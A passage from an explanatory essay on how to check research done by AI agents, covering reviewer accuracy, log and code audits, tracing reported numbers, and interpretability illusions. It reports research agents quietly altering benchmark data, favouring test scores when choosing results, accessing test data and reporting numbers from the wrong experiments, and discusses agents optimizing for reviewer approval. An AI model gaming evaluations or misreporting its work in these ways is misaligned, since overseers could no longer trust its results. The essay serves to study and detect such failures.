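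Without that sentence, eight readings by the standard reviewer flagged 30% of the defective programs and 16% of the correct ones. If one program in ten were defective, only about 17% of the flagged programs would really have a defect:

(0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.16) = 0.17.

The wording of the task also had a large effect. When Dong had the reviewer check single steps of scientific programs, it flagged 68.7% of the correct steps, sometimes because a step did not solve the whole problem. With a task description rewritten to focus on the step, it flagged 36.0% of the correct steps, but it also caught fewer of the defective ones (72.8%, down from 87.7%). A reviewer's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false alarm rate. Apparent false alarms also need checking, because in two of Dong's other studies the reviewer found real defects in items that were supposed to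 be clean.

### Reading the logs as well as the paper

Reviewers cannot detect some flaws by reading only the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out research and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, to avoid using data the models might have seen in training.

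In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%, and a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They found no such use of the labels, but two runs had changed the benchmark data without mentioning it in their papers. One Agent Laboratory run reported 71.0% where the limit was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the benchmark. Another run had replaced the data with a synthetic set.

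They also examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. They took five experiments ranked from best to worst and reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A sound selection process would ignore the change, but both systems favoured high test scores even when the other results were weak. Readers can't detect this from a paper that describes only the selected experiment.

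Luo and colleagues used a language model as an auditor. It classified 51% of cases correctly when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. The logs helped most with biased selection and the choice of benchmarks and metrics, and the code helped with evaluations that didn't match their description. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

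In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system around such a record. The system saves every query, report and code version, and separate audit agents can search these files, trace a claim or rerun an analysis. To test the audit agents, the researchers inserted errors into the record. The agents achieved an F1 score of 96.5%, which combines the share of errors they found with the share of their reported errors that were real.

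Among human reviewers, the proportion whose findings matched inserted errors was nine times as high for those who could use the audit agents as for those who had only the paper and code. The ratio alone doesn't show how well either group did, since it would be the same for 5% and 45% as for 10% and 90%. It also doesn't separate the effects of the first group's two advantages, a fuller record and an AI assistant to search it.

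The gap between 74% and 96.5% is partly due to different tasks and scoring methods. An inserted false claim probably conflicts with something else in the record, so an auditor can find it by comparing the two. A poor choice of benchmark creates no such conflict, so the auditor has to judge whether the choice was reasonable. But the audit agents also found a real fault when they discovered that the system had accessed test data while developing a model. Queen and colleagues found the round in which this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and reran the affected work.

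### Tracing a number to its source

With the full record, a program can also check whether each number in a paper comes from the experiment it supposedly describes. *Beyond fabrication* used a benchmark of 135 papers by AI agents, of which an AI judge passed only 21 on integrity. Two annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run, although people tend to describe such failures as invented results. The share of real values from the wrong source was 81% after correcting for how the study chose the numbers.

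Some of these mix-ups would invalidate a comparison. For example, one paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its new method's score. Others reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of one run as the average of three. One reported multiplier, 1.57, matched only a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

The study's checker works like this:

1. Extract each number from the paper, along with the words around it or the labels of its table cell.
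2. List every number in the agent's result files, along with its labels and file name. Leave out the agent's code and prose, since a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. Find the entries that round to the number in the paper.
4. Score how well each entry's labels match the paper's wording.
5. Repeat the search with ten slightly different numbers as decoys. Certify the original only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

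If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

Suppose the sentence has eight relevant words, the entry has five, and they share three. Together they contain ten different words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √8), or about 0.34.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result, and the annotators agreed that it came from the wrong source.

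Of the 85 results that the checker certified, the annotators could trace 78 to the right source. But it certified only about a third of the traceable results. Of the results it didn't certify, the annotators could trace 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. It missed some of these because a sentence contained several numbers, which weakened the match, or because a table was full of similar results, so the decoys matched equally well. A correct number may also not appear in the files at all, such as a gain of 4.2 points calculated from recorded accuracies of 81.3% and 85.5%.

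A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the traceable results, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. The two methods work well together. Of the 129 results not used for tuning, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. The checker can certify some results, and the model can help people decide which of the rest to examine first.

Neither method shows that the experiment itself was sound. A tracing program also can't detect a false number if an agent puts the same one in its paper, results file and log. In Dong's test, a tracing program flagged all 49 reports whose files were inconsistent, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in every file. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. Rerunning the code should expose them too, because it would produce a different number.

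### Whether real errors are harder to catch

Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give several reasons why this could happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Three of them bear directly on these tests:

- *Optimization for approval.* Training rewards agents for work that reviewers like. The mistakes that survive will tend to be those that reviewers miss.
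- *Unfamiliar mistakes.* An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.
- *Correlated outputs.* Copies of one model share training data and weights, and their studies may share assumptions.

Correlated errors can make a body of evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is 10%.

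The evidence about training agents against AI reviewers is indirect. The tampered designs in Ebadian and colleagues' benchmark weren't optimized for approval, but they often won it by seeming specific, open or conventional. An agent trained against such a reviewer could learn to make its designs seem this way even when they were unsound. In *Beyond fabrication*, the AI judge applied only about 2.4 criteria per paper to tracing numbers. An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 failed just 14% of these criteria, but the checker could certify only 14% of all its results, compared with 63% and 76% for two OpenAI agents. One hypothesis in the study is that this agent's headline numbers were right but many of its other numbers were hard to trace. If so, errors would have been concentrated in results the judge didn't check, but there is no evidence that training caused this.

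The misattributed numbers are weak evidence for the worry about unfamiliar mistakes, since people also copy figures from the wrong row. But people labeling errors for a study can find only those they recognize, and people miss familiar errors too. Before Ebadian and colleagues revealed which design was flawed, their validators wrongly chose the flawed one in 46 of the 166 pairs they later accepted as valid. The sample contained many difficult pairs, and this first choice was meant to prepare the validators, not test human skill, so the typical error rate could be lower.

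There is much better evidence that AI reviewers share blind spots. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from three different companies, and they failed an average of about 31% of the pairs in *Tampered ML*. If their failures were independent, all three would fail the same pair at most 3% of the time, or on about 53 pairs. They all failed the same 290. About a third of those are probably invalid, but that still leaves about 190. A single reviewer also tends to miss the same defects when it repeats a reading. Dong's standard reviewer caught 10.7% of the defective programs in one reading. Eight independent readings, each equally likely to catch any defect, would have caught 60%, but the eight readings caught 30%. Adding more AI reviewers therefore helps much less than it would if their failures were independent, even when they come from different companies.

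These dangers should be smaller where a measurement fixed in advance decides the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. Persuasive writing can't raise a method's score on a hidden test, and the test will reveal an unfamiliar mistake if that mistake lowers the score. Among Dong's programs, the hidden tests separated all the defective ones from the correct ones by definition, while eight readings found fewer than a third of the defective ones. Two AI raters also judged that 44 of 57 defects missed by three families of reviewers involved behaviour that the task description had never specified, so careful reading could not have settled those cases as the tests did.

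A measurement fixed in advance can still be the wrong one. Chen and colleagues' agents raised the score on one prompt injection benchmark with a method that made the model worse on another. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even work that seems clear-cut involves many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test and how to interpret a model's actions. They expect agents eventually to invent their own measurements, and a flaw in one would then affect every study that relied on it. In most fields, later failures would reveal the flaw, but if the measurement had helped to justify releasing a dangerous AI system, that failure could be a catastrophe.

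## Inventing a new test when no established check applies

The established checks whose history is known began with doubt about a particular result. Researchers noticed a clue that something was wrong, thought of a rival explanation, and found an experiment for which the claim and its rival predicted different results. AI agents can already run such experiments when somebody describes them, but there is much less evidence that they can come up with the experiments themselves.

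### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that stand for a single concept. They fed BERT a large set of sentences, chose a neuron in the last layer and read the ten sentences that activated it most. When the sentences were questions from Quora, neuron 221 looked easy to interpret because its top sentences were questions about what various songs meant.

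Testing the neuron on other texts provided the clue. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list had a clear pattern, so anyone using only one dataset would have had little reason to doubt it. Testing the neuron on more Quora questions would probably have seemed to confirm that it was about songs.

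One possible explanation was that people see patterns everywhere. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators lists of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences were chosen. Each list held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the activations, or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for random directions and 14% of the random lists. So most of the patterns were real, but neurons had no more of them than random directions did. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns.

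The best-fitting explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and sentences from one dataset mostly in their own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that resemble one another. Similarly, the northernmost villages in Italy are mostly German-speaking, but going north in another country won't lead to German speakers.

If this is right, the top sentences in a list with a pattern should be about as close to one another as each is to its nearest neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the overlap between these two sets of distances, which averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one (p = 0.0004). Both figures are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result is only moderate support.

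Some directions did have a stable meaning. The mistake was to infer a neuron's meaning from the sentences that activated it most in one dataset. For 915 common words, the researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, but by chance it would happen for fewer than one in a million.

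*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its prompts from the Pile, which combines many sources, and counts how many of those sources supplied each neuron's top prompts. Other researchers can now reuse this test, and a script could run it on every neuron in a model. The paper notes that the problem could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text.

### A patch that works through an unused route

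In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a model on one prompt but replaces some of its activations with those from another prompt. If the output changes to suit the second prompt, the replaced activations presumably carried the difference between the two. Newer methods replace only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, v, which has length 1:

patched = b + ((a − b) · v) v.

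Here b is the original activation vector and a is the one from the other prompt. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for the direction whose patch best produces the intended change.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a search can succeed in a layer that plays no part in the task. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a network should output its input, x. A direct route carries x to the output. A parallel layer has two neurons with activations (x, 0), and it adds twice the second neuron's activation to the output. The first neuron follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always 0, so the layer adds nothing.

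Now give the network an input of 1, and patch in activations from a run with an input of 5, along v = (0.71, 0.71):

1. The activations are a = (5, 0) and b = (1, 0), so they differ by (4, 0).
2. The difference along v is 4 × 0.71, or about 2.83.
3. Multiplying this by v gives (2, 2), so the patched activations are (3, 2).
4. The output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

After the patch, the network behaves exactly as if its input were 5, so the direction seems to carry the input. But replacing both neurons' activations completely gives (5, 0), and the output stays at 1. The patch changed the output by using the variation in the first neuron to switch on the second. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a *dormant* pathway.

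Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to work out that John gave a drink to Mary. Earlier work had traced how the model does this and found that a block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8 contributes little. They used DAS to look for a direction in that block that represents which name comes first. They also searched the *residual stream*, the running total of earlier layers' outputs that later layers read. For each patch, they measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds, that the patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

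| Activations replaced | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The clue is in the first two rows, where one direction in the block seemed to matter although the block as a whole did not. The unread part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the output by itself, like the first neuron in the example. A search can use many unread dimensions, because the block's output weights ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations. Without the unread part, the direction in the block lost most of its effect, while the one in the residual stream lost little.

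Makelov and colleagues found such directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The directions therefore depended on where the block was in the network, not on anything it had learned. This is evidence against the possibility that the block contained two real signals that normally cancel out. A standard randomization test could have revealed the problem if someone had thought to randomize only that block.

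The finding may also explain how Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing gave no reason to expect success. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a patch-like change to the activations closely imitated ROME's edits. When its unread part was removed, the change achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. A successful edit may therefore create a new route to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

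### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will usually have an unread part too. The residual-stream direction in the table supports this. An unread part is evidence against a direction only if the effect depends on that part.

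Wu and colleagues also argue that the removal test would reject a direction everyone accepts. Their example treats the direct route as a third neuron in the layer, which clearly carries the signal. The activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. They remove the part of the third neuron's direction that doesn't affect the output, and calculate that the patched network's output falls from 5 to 1.8. But they use a vector of length 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. With the right length, the output stays at 5 and the test accepts the direction.

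With the corrected calculation, the suspect direction also passes the test, which is a different problem. The output depends on only one combination of the three neurons, and patching along that combination always gives 5. So whether the test detects the dormant pathway depends on whether the direct route counts as part of the layer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction is artificial in their toy network, but defend it for real models, where different components tend to do different jobs.

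The two teams also disagree about how much the patch in layer 8 achieved. It flipped 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one component alone need not flip the answer. GPT-2 typically favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the log-odds leaves about 6.5 to 1, a substantial change that rarely flips the answer.

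The experiments on facts had a clearer weakness. The researchers derived each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not have worked for any others. The conference version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), reports that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, an author of the reply, is also an author of this version, which keeps "illusion" in its full title. The paper recommends searching in places such as the residual stream, where no route bypasses the patch, and checking how a patch produces its effect.

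### The clue behind the saliency tests

It is less clear how Adebayo and colleagues came to randomize networks to test saliency maps, but other researchers had already noticed that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map whichever class it is supposed to explain. If a map shows why a network labels a photograph "cat", it should change when someone asks about a different class.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, confirmed this and proposed that the method partly reconstructs the photograph. They proved it for a small network that compares random filters with each patch of the image. The argument runs roughly as follows:

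1. A filter's ReLU is active if multiplying the filter by the patch, number by number, gives a positive sum. For a patch (1, 0), this means any filter whose first number is positive.
2. The second numbers of these active filters are negative as often as positive, so they cancel out on average. The average filter therefore points in the same direction as the patch.
3. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients, so it adds up the active filters with positive weights only. With enough filters, the sum resembles the patch, and all the patches together resemble the photograph.
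4. Plain gradients also include negative weights. The filters then cancel out, leaving noise.

This result does not depend on the class. Nie and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation map for a random network showed the cat, as it should if the method reconstructs the image. If the method explained the network's decision, the map should have looked like noise. They also altered a photograph of a panda so that a trained network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

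They also randomized parts of a trained network, much as Adebayo and colleagues did that year. Randomizing only the final layers barely changed the guided backpropagation map, but randomizing the first layer blurred it. The two teams may have reached the idea independently. The theory covered guided backpropagation and a few related methods, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' procedure works for any saliency method, even one that nobody can analyse mathematically.

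### Three abilities that a new test may require

Inventing a test can call on three different abilities:

- *Finding a counterexample to a precise claim.* The claim itself specifies what would refute it. An altered image that fools a classifier refutes the claim that no such image exists.
- *Suspecting a confound.* Something other than the claimed cause could have produced the result, as the choice of dataset did for neuron 221.
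- *Noticing that a metric measures the wrong thing.* For example, the success of a patch doesn't measure whether the model normally uses the patched direction.

The evidence that AI can do this work is strongest for finding counterexamples. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The experts had been looking for this kind of weakness, so the model wasn't just the first to try. But everyone already agreed on what would count as an attack, so the model didn't have to work that out.

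The evidence on whether agents can find confounds is mixed. The agents in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment found shortcuts in the data that their designers had missed, but they found them by searching for a higher score. Nanda had no score to follow when suggesting that an ordinary probe could find the punctuation problem in the dataset of human and AI texts. An agent that finds confounds because they raise its score may not look for them in its own favorable results.

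*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, by the research group Epoch AI (November 2026), gives more reason for doubt. Epoch tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Anyone who had relied on a first attempt at interpreting neuron 221 would have concluded that it was about songs. But Epoch didn't ask the models to expose a false result, so this evidence is indirect, and an agent that reuses ideas could still catch a confound that resembles a known one.

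AI's ability to notice a bad metric has the least evidence behind it. Some of Ebadian and colleagues' pairs involved bad metrics, and the best AI reviewers picked the sound design in most of the pairs overall, but they always had a sound design for comparison. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which would handicap an agent judging its own metric.

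### When the answer key is wrong

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, March 2026) comes closer to testing the second and third abilities. It examined whether an AI agent could explain circuits as well as people had. The agent, based on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of a circuit and 20 prompts. To work out what each component did, the agent looked at which words the component responded to, patched its activations and translated its intermediate results into words. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, chose experiments to test them and revised them, using its tools about 14 times per component. A language model then grouped components with similar roles.

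The six tasks came from published studies. Two used the sentences about Mary and John, with different models. The other four involved comparing numbers, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects and tracking what each box contained. A second AI model, GPT-5, judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. By this measure the agent seemed competitive with human experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step. Haklay and colleagues then found three problems with the comparison.

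The published answers could be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one *attention head*, a component that moves information between words, as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token (word or word fragment) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 examples of general text, it gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases. That is probably well above chance in texts with many earlier tokens, so the label is partly right. But a judge that treats the label as the answer would penalize an agent for noticing the exceptions.

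Comparing final answers also gave the agent no credit for the experiments it designed to test some sensible rival explanations. For a head that seemed to deal with giving, it wrote sentences about talking instead, and others about companies instead of people. It also mentioned the same person twice to test whether a name's position mattered more than which person it referred to. These experiments are direct evidence that an agent can suspect confounds, at least while it investigates a component that somebody else has chosen.

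The third problem was memorization. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the Mary and John sentences, it listed the heads and their roles without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering that circuit. For the task about boxes, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one. This wasn't obvious from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes.

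To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its experimental results:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the agent saw the real results, and at α = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly fell until α passed 0.7, then dropped sharply. An agent that relied on memory alone would have scored just as well with shuffled results, so this agent must have used the evidence. The stable accuracy at lower values is harder to interpret, because the agent could have been relying on memory or recognizing the real pattern through the noise.

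Haklay and colleagues also proposed a metric that needs no published answer. It measures the distance between two attention heads by swapping their weights, which should hardly change the model's predictions if the heads do the same job. They swapped the weights that control where a head attends, and separately those that control what it copies. The distance is the average change in the predictions over the two swaps, measured as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the predictions stay the same.

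A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The score for one head is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from its own group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. These are the scores on the five tasks for which the researchers report them:

| Grouping | Range of average scores |
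|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| One-step system | −0.09 to 0.02 |
| Published by human researchers | 0.02 to 0.21 |

On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also agreed more with the published ones. On the fifth, which used the Mary and John sentences with the model Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated. The metric measures only how an agent groups the heads, so an agent could group them perfectly, describe every group wrongly and still get a high score. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

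The agent supplied the clue about the previous-token head, but people recognized what it meant for the scoring, designed the test for memory, and proposed the new metric. Nobody asked an AI system to try those three steps, so the study doesn't show that one would have failed.

### A test on past cases

Researchers could measure all three abilities with results that once looked convincing and later failed:

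1. Give an AI system the original claim, the data, the code and the model, but not the later criticism.
2. Ask for an experiment, and for a statement in advance of which results would count against the claim.
3. Run the experiment on the flawed case and on a similar case where the claim is true. Give credit only if it counts against the false claim and not against the true one.
4. If the system fails, give it the clue and let it try again. If it fails again, give it the rival explanation too.

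A different experiment that works as well as the historical test gets full credit, because step 3 doesn't require a judge to compare the two. Including a true claim also prevents a system from succeeding by objecting to everything. Step 4 shows where a system has difficulty. For neuron 221, a system might suggest testing clusters of similar sentences only after seeing the Wikipedia results. That would mean it can explain a contradiction but doesn't look for one. Researchers should report the score for each ability separately, because a high average could come mostly from counterexamples.

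Memorization is the main threat, since a system may have read about all the cases in this section. Changing the names and topics would help, but the system might still recognize a case's structure. Asking it directly what it knows about the case, as Haklay and colleagues did, would reveal some of the remaining memorization. Researchers could also corrupt the evidence, for example by shuffling the results. If the system still raises the same objection, it probably didn't base the objection on the results.

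A stronger safeguard is to change the flaw so that the historical test no longer exposes it. For example, a neuron's top sentences could be about songs in every dataset, but only when the sentences are short. Anyone who only remembered to try another dataset would then wrongly accept the claim. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron could send its signal to the next layer, which ignores it. Removing the part of the patch that the first layer's output weights ignore would then change nothing, although the patch would still work through a dormant pathway. The system would have to follow the signal one layer further to detect this.

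The best material would be errors that researchers have found in their own work but not yet published. There may not be many, which would make the results uncertain. If a system solved 12 of 20 pairs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Several variants of each flaw would give more pairs, but a system that solved one variant would probably solve the others too, so they would add less information than new cases.

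Even unpublished cases contain only errors that somebody noticed. To find out whether AI can expose errors that everyone has missed, researchers would have to let it try to refute results that people still believe, as Claude did with HAWK. Each refutation would be informative, but a failure to refute a result would be harder to interpret, because the result might be true.
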